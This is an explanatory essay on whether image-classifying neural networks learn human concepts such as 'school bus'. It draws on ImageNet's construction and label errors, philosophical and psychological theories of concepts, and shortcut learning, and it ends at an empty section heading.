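# Neural networks and human concepts of objects such as school buses and road signs

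## What an image classifier is trained to do

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "school bus", "ostrich" or "stop sign". For more than a decade the best classifiers have been neural networks. Engineers train such a network by collecting many pictures, sorting them into groups, and running a procedure that adjusts the network until its outputs agree with the sorting. They don't give it a description of a school bus. The best-known collection of sorted pictures is ImageNet. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recounts that in 2012 a neural network by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton beat every other entry in the yearly ImageNet contest by a wide margin. Networks have improved a good deal since. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models, and the strongest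 gave the right label, out of 1,000 possible ones, to about 91% of the test photographs.

A network that can sort pictures of school buses from other pictures has learned something about school buses, but it is disputed whether it has learned what people mean by "school bus". A person who has the human concept can also draw conclusions (children may be about to cross the road), combine the idea with others (a school bus turned into a camper van) and discuss these thoughts with someone else. An image classifier is trained only to sort pictures.

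### From pixels to probabilities

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, and each pixel consists of three numbers, for red, green and blue. A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels, so the network receives only 150,528 numbers. These pass through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple fixed function to the sum, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The result is the unit's activation, and the activations of one layer are the input of the next. Two layers with enough units can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes (Freiesleben, 2023, *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*), but finding the weights is hard.

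Most work on images uses one of two designs. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so it responds to the same local patterns in the corner as in the middle. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and computes each patch's activations from those of all the other patches, weighting each according to its content.

The last layer produces one score per class. To turn scores into probabilities, the network raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total over all classes:

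p(class k) = e^(score of k) / sum of e^(score) over all classes

The classifier gives each category a positive score, and the scores add up to 1. A photograph might get 0.7 for "school bus", 0.2 for "minibus" and 0.1 for all the other categories combined.

Training needs a number that measures how bad this output is. This is usually the cross-entropy loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability on the right class. With 0.7 on the right class, the loss is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. At 0.99 it would be 0.01, and at 0.01 it would be 4.6, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. The formula ignores how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong classes. Freiesleben observes that one could think it worse to mistake a leopard for an elephant than for a cheetah, and one could build a loss that reflects this, but the standard loss does not. If a network comes to treat minibuses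 as closer to school buses than ostriches are, the reason must lie in the pictures and the network's design, because the loss contains no information about which classes are similar.

Gradient descent then lowers the loss. For every weight, it computes how much the loss would change if that weight grew slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. The slope of the loss for each final score is the probability the network gave minus the probability it should have given. In the example, the score for "school bus" gets an upward push of 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and the other 999 scores share a downward push of the same total size. The chain rule of calculus gives the corrections for the earlier layers. The procedure repeats for each batch of pictures, usually going through the whole collection many times.

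Low loss on these pictures proves little by itself, since a large network can fit even random noise perfectly, as Freiesleben points out. Researchers therefore adjust the weights on a training set and measure accuracy on a separate test set.

### What happens if two labels swap names

The label in all this is a number. In the list of ImageNet classes on the site of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, the ostrich is class 9, and the school bus comes several hundred places later. Suppose someone swaps the two names throughout the data, so that every photograph of a school bus carries the label "ostrich" and the other way round. (The pair has some history: Communications of the ACM recounts how a network in 2013 classified a school bus as an ostrich after pixel changes too small for a person to notice.)

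Exchanging the weights that lead to a network's "school bus" output with those that lead to its "ostrich" output makes the network give "ostrich" the probability it previously gave "school bus", and vice versa, on every photograph. If the two labels in the training data are also exchanged, the loss stays the same. The slopes of the loss are the same too, apart from the exchange, so the original and altered networks remain copies of each other, with the two outputs exchanged, after every step of gradient descent. Training starts from random weights, and the exchanged starting weights are exactly as likely as the original ones. Renaming the categories therefore doesn't change what the network learns, even if nonsense syllables replace all 1,000 names.

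The word "school bus" therefore contributes nothing to training, and neither does anything a person knows through the word, such as that pupils need to get home from school. Any human meaning that reaches the network comes through how the photographs are grouped. If someone moved half the school buses into the ostrich group, training would push the network towards a rule for that mixture.

The renaming argument shows that any concept a classifier has must come from photographs and the way someone sorted them. It does not show that a classifier lacks concepts, because words are arbitrary for people too. A child who grew up calling school buses "ostriches" would have the ordinary concept under an unusual name. The argument also applies only to classifiers whose labels are bare numbers. Names matter a lot for models that learn from text too. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of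 ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, found that one such model recognised none of the horses in the class "sorrel" under that name but 98% of them under "common sorrel horse".

### How ImageNet got its groups

If the labels get all their meaning from how the photographs are grouped, it matters who grouped them and how. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the dataset was built. ImageNet's makers started from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns into sets of synonyms and places narrower terms under broader ones. For the contest they chose 1,000 of these sets, none of which falls under another. They entered the synonyms into several image search engines, sometimes with a broader word added ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet"), and repeated the searches in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Then they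 paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, to check the results. Each worker saw a definition, a link to Wikipedia and a set of candidate photographs, and marked the ones that contained the object. A photograph was included if enough workers agreed, and the number required was higher for Burmese cats than for cats in general. The version in use since 2012 has 1,281,167 training photographs, between 732 and 1,300 per class, with 50,000 more for validation and 100,000 for the final test. Most researchers report accuracy on the validation set because the labels for the final test set are not public.

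The workers who check the photographs rely on human concepts. WordWeb Online's *school bus* entry, for example, gives the definition "A bus used to transport children to or from school", which describes the bus's use but not its colour or shape. A worker who reads a definition like this knows why the photographs belong together, whereas the network receives only the photographs and a number for their category.

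The workers had limited influence on the grouping, however. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) stress in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* that the search query had already fixed each photograph's label. Workers could only accept or reject it, and they did not know what the other classes were. A worker who does not know that the list contains 24 breeds of terrier has little reason to check which breed a photograph shows. When Tsipras and colleagues had 10,000 validation photographs annotated again, 2,156 turned out to contain objects from more than one class, and for 650 of these most annotators chose a main object other than the labelled one. On such pictures, the networks they tested still matched the official label far more often than a random choice among the objects would. For example, photographs in the class "pickelhaube", the spiked Prussian helmet, usually also show a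 military uniform. People tend to name the uniform as the main object, but networks output "pickelhaube" because they have learned a regularity in how the photographs were collected.

Estimates of the label error rate differ widely. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test photographs by hand, found five mistakes, and put precision at 99.7%. Volkov and colleagues, whose trained annotators studied related classes side by side and rewrote unclear definitions, judged about 12% of the validation labels wrong, including those of the 3.8% of photographs that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. They also found that a third of the photographs deserve several labels. Much of the gap probably comes from how the question was asked. An annotator asked "Does this contain a canoe?" can easily say yes to a photograph of a kayak if nobody has mentioned kayaks.

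In some ImageNet classes, most of the photographs don't match the class name. WordNet defines "sunglass" as a lens that focuses the sun's rays to start a fire, but Kisel and colleagues report that the photographs in that class show ordinary sunglasses, which have another class of their own. Only one of the 50 validation photographs labeled "black-footed ferret" shows a black-footed ferret. Most classes match their names much better, but a network that reproduced the "sunglass" class perfectly would have learned its task without learning what a sunglass is.

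Networks do seem to fit such quirks. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) collected new labels for the validation set and found that recent gains in accuracy shrank considerably when they scored the models against those labels. In the 2026 comparison, corrected labels raised the scores of general models that handle both pictures and text by five to six percentage points, and those of ImageNet-trained classifiers by at most 1.2. We would expect this difference if the classifiers had partly learned the old labelling habits, but the corrections cover only the validation set, and nobody has checked the training labels as carefully.

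### The best possible classifier, and where the data stop

Kisel and colleagues found 29 pairs of identical photographs in the validation set with a different label on each copy. A network computes its output from the pixels, so it must give the same output for both copies and cannot be fully right about both. The best outcome of training would be a network that puts half the probability on each label.

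The same reasoning works for any proportions. Suppose that among photographs that look a certain way, 80% are labelled "laptop" and 20% "notebook", which is a separate ImageNet class. If the network puts probability q on "laptop" and the rest on "notebook", its average loss is −0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q). This is lowest, at 0.50, when q = 0.8. A more confident output of 0.99 would raise the average loss to 0.93. Cross-entropy therefore pulls the output towards the conditional probability of the label given the picture, written P(Y | X), where Y is the label and X is the pixels. An ideal classifier would estimate perfectly how often each label goes with pictures like this one. That target includes any habits and mistakes of the labelling process, but it doesn't specify what the object is for.

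The target is also undefined for some inputs. Freiesleben points out that the best predictor has a definite value only for inputs with a positive probability of occurring. For other inputs there is no label frequency to estimate, and the choice of output does not affect the average loss. The overwhelming majority of possible inputs are of this second kind. With 256 brightness levels per number, a 224-by-224 picture can take more than 10^362,000 forms, and nearly all of them look like static. The network still returns probabilities for every one. Slate (2015) reported on researchers who produced a pattern of black and yellow bars that a leading network labelled "school bus" with more than 99% certainty. The training set contained no photograph that determined the right output for those bars.

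A classifier can also fail on pictures that differ only slightly from its training data. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when the positions changed, because its decision rule, the mapping it applied from pictures to labels, relied on location. A rule based on shape would have fitted the training pictures equally well, and so would one that counted white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules give the same labels on pictures like the training ones, so testing on such pictures cannot show which rule the network learned. *Predicting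 is not Understanding* (2022) measures how far a problem is from having a unique solution by how many distinct models can be trained on the same data under suitable constraints.

Such rules can be told apart under a distribution shift, which is a difference between the pictures a network was trained on and those it is later given. Shifts can arise without an experimenter creating them. ImageNet's makers gathered the validation photographs by the same method as the training photographs, up to three years later, but Kisel and colleagues found that the two sets differed. The training class "canoe" consists mostly of canoes, with many kayaks and other boats, while the validation class contains only kayaks. In the "planetarium" class, 34 of the 50 validation photographs show the same building in Buenos Aires.

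Several rules can fit the same training data, so which one a network learns also depends on other factors. One is the network's design. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have used location in the star and moon task because of its design. The starting weights and the path of gradient descent may also matter. Geirhos and colleagues doubt that larger datasets will remove the problem, because even very large ones contain systematic regularities that the intended rule does not need.

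A description of how a network is trained does not settle what the trained network has. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, grants that a neural network is, from one point of view, just a function whose parameters are adjusted step by step to fit data. He adds that the human body is, biochemically speaking, just a very complex macromolecule, and that this description leaves out what brains can do. So one has to ask which of the many rules that fit the photographs the network learns, and whether having that rule amounts to having a concept of a school bus.

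## What it is to have a concept of a school bus

Whether a rule for sorting photographs amounts to a concept of a school bus depends on what a concept is, and philosophers and psychologists disagree about that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) lists three main options. A concept may be a mental representation that serves as a building block of thoughts. It may be an ability, which for the concept of a cat would be the ability to tell cats from other things and draw certain conclusions about them. Or it may be an abstract object, roughly the meaning of a word, which would exist even if nobody grasped it.

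Those who think concepts are mental representations object that the abilities view doesn't explain the abilities themselves, in particular the ability to think an unlimited number of new thoughts. Michael Dummett argued against them that a representation explains nothing until someone says what gives it meaning. A person or a network can be tested for a concept without settling this dispute, because on any of these views, having a concept normally brings abilities with it.

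Freiesleben describes two roles that concepts play, without defining them. The first is sorting. A concept applies to some objects and not to others, and someone who has learned it can tell fairly competently which are which. He calls the second role functional, meaning that someone who has the concept can carry out tasks with it, as a child who has learned addition can solve sums she has never seen. He counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it, which is easily true of "school bus". Training an image classifier rewards only sorting, so whether the classifier learns a human concept depends largely on how much more than sorting the concept involves.

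### Definitions and resemblances

The oldest account, the "classical" theory, identifies a concept with a definition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts* explains that a definition gives conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. For example, every bachelor must be unmarried and a man, and anyone who is both is a bachelor. The theory is attractive because one short list of conditions would explain how people learn a concept, how they apply it and what it refers to.

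It is hard to list conditions that all school buses meet and nothing else does. The dictionary's "bus used to transport children to or from school" excludes a new school bus on the factory lot, which has not transported anyone yet, and may include a city bus full of pupils at eight in the morning. Changing "used" to "designed" would exclude an old coach that a village school bought second-hand. Philosophers have had the same trouble defining knowledge. Edmund Gettier showed in 1963 that "justified true belief" does not define it, and after dozens of papers philosophers still have not agreed on a replacement. "Prime number" and "grandmother" can be defined, and a legislature can write a definition of school buses, but everyday concepts rarely come with one.

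Definitions also fail to explain why some members of a category seem better examples than others. People are quicker to judge that apples are fruit than that plums are, although both would satisfy any definition of fruit. To find the source of such differences, Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, had 400 students list the attributes of 20 items from each of six categories, including vehicles. Earlier ratings had ranked the vehicles from most typical, a car, to least typical, an elevator, with the bus third. Almost no attribute belonged to all 20 members of a category. Rosch and Mervis then scored each attribute by the number of members that had it, and each member by the sum of its attributes' scores. For vehicles, the ranking by this sum had a correlation of 0.92 with the ranking by typicality, where 1 would mean the same order. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes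 in common, and the five least typical had two. Rosch and Mervis suspect that people feel so sure a definition must exist because they think of the best examples, which do have a lot in common.

On the resulting prototype theory, a concept is a summary of what members of a category tend to be like, and a thing belongs to the category if it matches the summary closely enough. Rosch and Mervis connect this with cue validity, which is how often a cue occurs in a category divided by how often it occurs in all the relevant categories. Suppose that 90 of the 100 school buses in a town are yellow, and so are 30 other vehicles. The cue validity of yellow is then 90/120, or 0.75. If all 100 school buses and 900 other buses have a row of side windows, the cue validity of the windows is only 0.1. A school bus is a special kind of bus, and such narrow categories share most of their attributes with similar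 categories, so people have to rely mostly on a few cues to tell them apart.

Cue validity is the conditional probability of a category given a cue. An image classifier estimates a similar probability for whole pictures, so prototype theory, of all the accounts, makes human sorting most like a classifier's. But the attributes in Rosch and Mervis's experiments include "you drive it", which is not a property of pixels. *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* (Hampton, 1998) argues that prototypes contain information about function, origin and behaviour, and calls a purely perceptual version of the theory a straw man. A classifier could therefore weigh cues much as people do and still lack most of the cues that people use.

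On exemplar theories, a person remembers individual school buses, rather than a summary of them, and compares each new vehicle with those memories. Someone who once rode a white school bus would then find the next white one easier to recognize, whereas that one bus would barely change an average over hundreds of yellow ones. For many purposes the difference is small. Hampton's (2007) model of sorting, in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, works equally well with either kind of theory.

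### Explanations and purposes

People use more than resemblance to categorize things. The psychologist Frank Keil told children about an animal that was born a skunk but came to look and behave like a cat. The children reliably said it was still a skunk, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science recounts. Results like this led to the view that concepts work like the terms of a scientific theory. In Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin's 1985 version, a thing belongs to a category if it fits the causal explanation behind that category. Hampton compares this to a doctor looking for the condition that best explains a patient's symptoms.

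Someone who understands what a school bus is for knows why it is yellow and has rows of seats. The colour makes the bus easy to see, which matters because children cross the road near it. A person with only a list of typical features could not work out that a bus that takes prisoners to court also needs the seats, but doesn't need an arm that swings out to stop traffic.

The evidence that people sort by such theories is mixed. Lance Rips described a bird-like creature that hazardous chemicals had turned into something insect-like. His participants judged it more similar to an insect but more likely to be a bird, so its history seems to have outweighed its looks. Hampton points out that each participant made all the judgements together and may have felt some pressure to vary their answers. In an experiment of his own, people read about an animal whose parents were zebras but which, after a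 special diet, looked and behaved just like a horse. Only a third agreed that it was really a zebra. Hampton allows that some of the others may have thought a diet can change what an animal is, but they clearly did not judge by parentage alone.

A philosophical objection is that people's theories differ. A mechanic and a six-year-old believe very different things about school buses. If a concept gets its content from the whole theory around it, they have different concepts of a school bus, and it is hard to explain how they could disagree about whether a particular vehicle is one.

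For artefacts such as school buses, Kelemen and Carey (2007) give the designer's purpose the role that parentage and inner nature play in people's concepts of animals such as skunks. In their view, which draws on Keil and on the psychologist Paul Bloom, an artefact's essence is the function its designer originally intended. That function explains the object's visible properties and possible uses, and makes it the kind of thing it is. Even preschoolers seem to care about design. In *Was It Designed To Do That?*, Asher and Kemler Nelson (2008) found that children who heard an implausible function for an object kept asking what it was for, more than children who heard a plausible one.

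Purpose alone does not determine how people classify artefacts either. Barbara Malt and Eric Johnson described a rubber sphere, pulled by dolphins, that its makers built and sold to carry people over water. Its physical features affected whether people accepted it as a boat more than its function did. So a person's concept of a school bus probably includes both what it is for and what it looks like, and no experiment has shown that one always overrides the other.

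### Combining ideas and relying on other people

The philosopher Jerry Fodor rejected the views that concepts are definitions, prototypes or theories. He held that the concept behind a simple word has no meaningful parts and gets its content from its connection to things in the world, a view called conceptual atomism. One of his main arguments against prototypes is based on how concepts combine. Anyone who can think about school buses and about the colour purple can think about a purple school bus, even if they have never seen one. As Hampton (2017) explains in *Compositionality and Concepts*, the argument is that concepts must combine so that the whole follows from the parts, but the prototype of a complex phrase generally does not follow from the prototypes of its words, so concepts cannot be prototypes. The standard example is "pet fish", which people think of as brightly coloured, though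 they don't think this of pets or of fish. Similarly, a typical school bus is yellow with flashing lights, but neither a typical school nor a typical bus is. Many combinations, such as "school bus last washed in March", have no prototype at all.

Defenders of prototypes have several replies. One is that a prototype is only part of a concept and that a further core allows concepts to be combined, though they disagree about what the core is. Whatever the mechanism, people combine concepts all the time, and an account that omitted this would miss much of what concepts are for.

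Fodor's view belongs to a tradition called externalism, which holds that meaning depends on more than what is in a person's head. In 1975, Hilary Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech. He argued that his word "elm" still referred to elms, because other speakers of his language could tell the difference. In 1979, Tyler Burge imagined a patient who believes that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. A doctor tells him that arthritis affects only joints, and he accepts the correction. Burge concluded that the patient had a false belief about arthritis all along, rather than a true belief about some wider category of his own. If the patient had grown up among people who also used the word for pains in the thigh, he would have had a different concept, even if everything inside his body were the same.

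A visitor to the United States who calls every bus full of children a school bus until a driver corrects her is in the same position as the patient. She accepts that the driver knows more about the category she was already talking about, and doesn't claim that she meant something else by the phrase.

Externalism causes difficulties for the sorting requirement. Freiesleben expects someone who has learned a concept to apply it fairly competently, yet Putnam could not sort elms from beeches. One could reply that Putnam had borrowed the word without learning the concept, but then most people lack most of the concepts they talk with. If deferring to experts is enough, however, then having a concept does not require sorting well. Deference also has conditions. Putnam knew that elms were trees and that there was a right answer he didn't have, and he would have changed his use of the word if a botanist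 had corrected him. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) extends externalism to the outputs of AI systems.

Some things also depend on other people for their existence. John Searle's formula for them is "X counts as Y in context C". A piece of printed paper (X) counts as a ten-dollar bill (Y) in the United States (C) because people there collectively accept it as one. A bus can carry children without anyone's acceptance, but drivers are obliged to stop for it only because traffic law gives it a special status. Understanding this part of the concept requires knowing something about rules and who is entitled to make them.

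### Six abilities

Each of these accounts describes something people can do with a concept. The table lists these abilities separately because a person or network could have one without another.

| Ability | Example | Where it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Telling school buses from minibuses | Definitions, prototypes and exemplars; Freiesleben's sorting role |
| Recognising through changes of appearance | Knowing that a school bus under snow is still one | Theory accounts |
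| Inferring | Expecting children near a bus that has stopped | Theory accounts; the abilities view; Freiesleben's functional role |
| Combining | Understanding "a school bus with no seats" | Fodor's argument against prototypes |
| Grasping function | Knowing what the bus is for, and what status the rules give it | Kelemen and Carey on design; Searle on conventions |
| Accepting correction | Giving up a mistaken use when someone better informed explains | Putnam and Burge |

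The abilities overlap in practice. For example, knowing what a school bus is for makes it easier to recognise one in new paint, and many inferences about school buses start from their function. But a person can have one ability without another. A toddler may point out every school bus on the street without knowing what a school is, and an adult who has only read about American school buses may know their purpose but not that they are yellow.

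### A white bus, a camper and a toy

The accounts differ on unusual objects. A school bus painted white lacks one of the best cues to what it is, so a person or program that relied mainly on colour would no longer recognise it. On Kelemen and Carey's view it is still a school bus, because its designer's purpose has not changed. A yellow city bus has the colour of a school bus but not the purpose. People who know both the usual colour and the purpose of school buses can identify both vehicles correctly, but only if they have some information besides the paint. In a photograph, that might be the lettering on the side or the stop arm.

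How much an object's colour can vary before people stop accepting it as a member of a category probably depends on the category. Rips had people imagine a round object halfway in size between the largest quarter (25-cent coin) and the smallest pizza they could think of. They judged it more similar to a quarter (69%) but more likely to be a pizza (63%), presumably because coins have a fixed size and pizzas don't. Rips concluded that category membership is not a matter of similarity. Hampton replies that people may require more similarity for a quarter than for a pizza. In a place where every school bus is the same official yellow, people might likewise reject a cream-coloured one, even though it looks more like a school bus than like anything else.

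If a couple replace a school bus's seats with beds and a stove, the result is harder to classify. It is still a school bus if the original designer's intention decides the matter, but the couple are designers too, and they intended to make a camper. In experiments where an object's current use differs from its maker's purpose, people have tended to classify it by the maker's purpose, but that doesn't help much here because the two makers had different purposes. Calling it a "converted school bus" avoids the choice. The phrase also shows why combining concepts matters, because a listener can work out from it what the vehicle was, what happened to it, and that it probably no longer takes children to school. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reads Wittgenstein as saying that people impose a definition on a category to suit their goals when they use it. A collector of old buses and an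 official who has to register the camper could then classify it differently without either being confused.

Most adults would call a toy school bus or a drawing of one "a school bus", but they would also say that neither could take a child to school. These answers are consistent because the word can refer to a school bus or to a representation of one. A classifier with one label for all of these gives the same output for the toy, the drawing and the vehicle, so the output alone doesn't show whether the classifier distinguishes between them. That output shouldn't be counted as a mistake, since people use the word in the same way. But people also expect different things of a toy, a drawing and a vehicle.

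The last example is a stop sign lying in the workshop where somebody has just painted it. It is a stop sign by its shape, its lettering and its maker's purpose, but no driver has to stop for it because, in Searle's terms, it is not in a context where it counts as an order. A person who understands stop signs can say both that it is a stop sign and that nobody has to stop for it. Someone who stopped walking whenever he passed the workbench would have recognised the sign without understanding what makes it count as an order.

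### How consistent people are

Human concepts are less orderly than these cases suggest. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) gave 30 students 540 pairs such as "apple – fruit" and asked them in two separate sessions whether the first belonged to the second. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber is not, but they disagreed with each other about bookends, and often with their own earlier answers. According to the textbook chapter *Nature of Categories*, people changed their minds about borderline items up to 22% of the time. The casual setting does not seem to explain this, since Hampton, Dubois and Yeh found that giving people a technical purpose for sorting did not make their answers any more all-or-none.

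People's categories do not always fit together logically either. In *A demonstration of intransitivity in natural categories*, Hampton (1982) had students judge whether particular objects were chairs, whether chairs were furniture and whether the objects were furniture. People may accept a car seat as a chair but not as furniture, which is inconsistent if they also hold that every chair is furniture. When students had accepted that chairs are furniture, 22% of their judgements followed this inconsistent pattern, and the figure was 21% in a second experiment with other categories. Students in the second experiment did not take back the general statements after judging the exceptions.

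Hampton chose the objects to produce this effect, so the percentages don't tell us how often it happens in ordinary life. Some cases may also arise because a word has two senses. A car headlamp could be a lamp in one sense, while only the household kind is furniture. Hampton checked for this by looking at the students who had answered consistently, and found that double meanings could explain only about half of the items. He concludes that to most people "chairs are furniture" means that chairs typically are. People presumably mean "school buses are yellow" no more strictly, and they aren't making a mistake about the white one when they say it.

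If a classifier gives an uncertain answer about a vehicle that people also disagree about calling a school bus, that is no evidence that it lacks the human concept. A network that gave definite, consistent answers to every borderline case would differ from people in that respect. Errors on clear cases are stronger evidence that a network lacks the concept, because people agree on those cases.

### Whether having a concept comes in degrees

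It may seem to follow that belonging to a category is always a matter of degree, but typicality alone does not show this. Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith pointed out that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, although both are fully birds. They inferred that typicality and membership have different psychological sources. Hampton's 2007 paper answers that both could depend on the same similarity. He illustrates the point with two functions of a variable x:

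f(x) = e^x / (1 + e^x)

g(x) = e^x

When x rises from 4 to 6, g grows from about 55 to 403, while f rises only from 0.98 to almost 1. If typicality behaves like g and membership like f, the robin can be far more typical than the penguin while both count as birds for practical purposes. Data on 482 items in 17 categories closely fit a curve with roughly the same shape as f. The proportion of people who accept an item as a member stays near zero at low typicality, rises steeply over a middle range, and levels off near one.

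A two-class classifier also computes f, with x as the difference between the two classes' scores. People and networks thus both apply yes-or-no categories to a continuous quantity, so a network's graded outputs are not evidence that it lacks a concept.

A person's *possession* of a concept, by contrast, is arguably all-or-nothing. Burge's patient either has thoughts about arthritis or doesn't. If his error meant that he had only half the concept, it would be hard to say what he was wrong about or how the doctor could contradict him. Atomism also supports this view, because a concept's link to the world does not obviously come in degrees.

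Freiesleben holds that learning a concept comes in degrees. His example is a child who can add positive numbers but not yet negative ones. She has learned something about addition but still has more to learn. I think both sides are partly right, since someone can think about school buses while understanding them badly. But this leaves open how little understanding is enough, and philosophers who stress deference set that minimum much lower than those who stress inference.

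Degrees of understanding also do not form a single scale. A toddler who spots every school bus and an adult who has only read about them each have something the other lacks, and there is no obvious way to weigh recognizing the buses against understanding what they are for. Edouard Machery argues that psychologists call such different things concepts that they should give up the notion and speak of prototypes, theories and so on separately. Critics reply that a notion can be useful without picking out one uniform kind of thing. They then need to explain what unites prototypes, theories and the rest, and a natural answer is that they are all about the same category. But a prototype of school buses might exclude a white bus that a theory of them includes, so the two may not cover the same category.

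In people, the parts of a concept work together. A driver who recognises a school bus slows down because of what she knows about children, and if someone tells her that the bus is now a camper, she changes her expectations without having to learn to see it differently. Someone who thinks the parts must work together will not accept high scores on separate tests as proof of a concept. But no single test is essential, least of all sorting photographs. A blind pupil who rides the bus to school every morning would fail that test, but nobody would say she lacks the concept.

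## Cues that separate the classes without defining them

Yellow paint does not make a vehicle a school bus, yet a program that looked only at paint would get most American school buses right. A common argument for the view that image classifiers lack human concepts starts from successes of this kind:

1. Training rewards a network for using any cue that helps to separate the labels, whether or not the cue has anything to do with what the object is.
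2. In most collections of photographs, many different cues separate the labels.
3. Networks take up some of these cues more readily than others because they are easier to learn.
4. So the decision rule that a network ends up with may differ from the one people use.

The first premise follows from the cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the probability that the network gives to the right label. The next two premises are claims about photographs and networks, so they need evidence. The conclusion is only that the rules may differ, so it remains possible that they agree.

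### Sorting buses by colour or by outline

In an invented example, an engineer trains a classifier on 500 photographs of school buses and 500 of other vehicles. Of the school buses, 490 are yellow. Of the other vehicles, 10 are yellow, all of them taxis. All 500 school buses have the long, boxy outline of a bus, and so do 60 of the other vehicles, which are city buses in other colours.

A rule that calls every yellow vehicle a school bus is right about 490 of the 500 photographs in each group, or 98%. A rule based on outline is right about all 500 school buses and 440 of the 500 other vehicles, or 94% overall. The colour rule would also be more accurate on new photographs of the same kind.

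The engineer then takes the classifier to a town with 100 school buses, 20 of them white, and 100 other vehicles, including 40 yellow taxis and 12 city buses. The colour rule misses the 20 white school buses and accepts the 40 taxis, so its accuracy falls to 70%. The outline rule misclassifies only the 12 city buses, so its accuracy stays at 94%.

A network can also combine cues. A rule that requires both yellow paint and a bus outline classifies 99% of the training photographs correctly, because the taxis lack the outline and the city buses lack the colour. In the town it gets 90% right, because it still misses the white school buses. The folding stop arm is more closely related to the purpose of a school bus, since it protects children who cross the road. If it is visible on 60% of the school buses in both the training photographs and the town, and on no other vehicle, a rule based on it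 alone gets 80% right in each.

| Rule for "school bus" | Training photographs | New town |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 98% | 70% |
| Bus outline | 94% | 94% |
| Yellow and bus outline | 99% | 90% |
| Visible stop arm | 80% | 80% |

The combined rule misclassifies only ten training photographs, those of the white school buses, and the stop arm is visible in about six of them. The stop arm is the cue most closely connected with the purpose of the bus, but adding it to the rule would correct only about six photographs in a thousand. The loss would hardly fall, so training does little to make the network learn that cue.

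Perfect learning would not solve the problem either. Among the training vehicles that have a bus outline but are not yellow, 10 are school buses and 60 are city buses. A network that had only these two cues and learned exactly how often each label goes with them would give such a vehicle a 14% chance of being a school bus. In the town, 20 of the 32 such vehicles, or 63%, are school buses.

The outline rule also differs from the human concept, even though it stayed accurate after the move. It calls every city bus a school bus, and the town happened to have only 12 city buses. With 60, its accuracy would also have dropped to 70%, so a rule that passes one distribution shift may still fail another.

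### Shortcuts in real collections

Geirhos and colleagues, in their paper on shortcut learning, arrange decision rules in four levels, each contained in the one before. The first level holds every possible rule, including useless ones such as calling anything with wheels a school bus. The second holds the rules that label the training photographs correctly, some by memorising them. The third holds the rules that also work on new photographs of the same kind. Shortcuts belong to this level because they pass the usual test but fail under a distribution shift where the intended rule would still work. The fourth level contains only the intended rule.

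The colour rule is a shortcut by this definition, but only because the engineer wanted the network to recognise something other than yellow vehicles. Geirhos and colleagues accept that what counts as the intended solution depends on who is judging. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, illustrates this with a classifier that sorts photographs into land birds and water birds. Water in the background is a spurious cue if the classifier is supposed to go by the bird's body, but if someone wants to sort birds by habitat, the background is relevant and the shape of the bill is spurious. A cue can match the labels perfectly and still be spurious, because whether it is spurious depends on what the classifier is meant to do.

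The survey divides spurious cues by where they come from. Some exist in the world, such as water in the background, because water birds really are on water more often than other birds. Others come from how people collect pictures, for instance if one photographer took all the water bird photos and signed them.

Cows are an example of the first kind. Most photographs of cows show grass, and according to Geirhos and colleagues, networks that recognise cows in a field can fail to recognise one on a beach. A network can also label a green hillside without animals as a herd of grazing sheep. A medical classifier combined the two kinds. It detected pneumonia well in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on its scans, and some hospitals had many more pneumonia patients than others.

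Photographers' tags also misled a horse classifier, which Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues examined in 2016. About a fifth of the horse photographs in a standard collection had the same copyright tag in a corner. The researchers mapped which pixels contributed most to the classifier's output, and the map highlighted the tag. When they removed the tag, the classifier no longer reported a horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier reported one. The classifier was of an older kind than neural networks, so shortcuts are a problem of learning from labelled examples in general. *Navigating Shortcuts* counts this among the cases where a model's success depended on something people had not meant it to use.

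These examples might be exceptions. Networks that have no access to whole objects give a better measure of how much of ImageNet can be classified from such cues. Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge built a version of ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer convolutional network, that processes small patches separately and then adds up the evidence. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) reports that a version limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of the photographs, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary network and 0.5% for five random guesses from the 1,000 labels. No patch of that size contains the outline of a bus, so much of ImageNet can be classified without outlines. The second premise therefore holds at least for the dataset used in most of the research.

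### Why easy cues win

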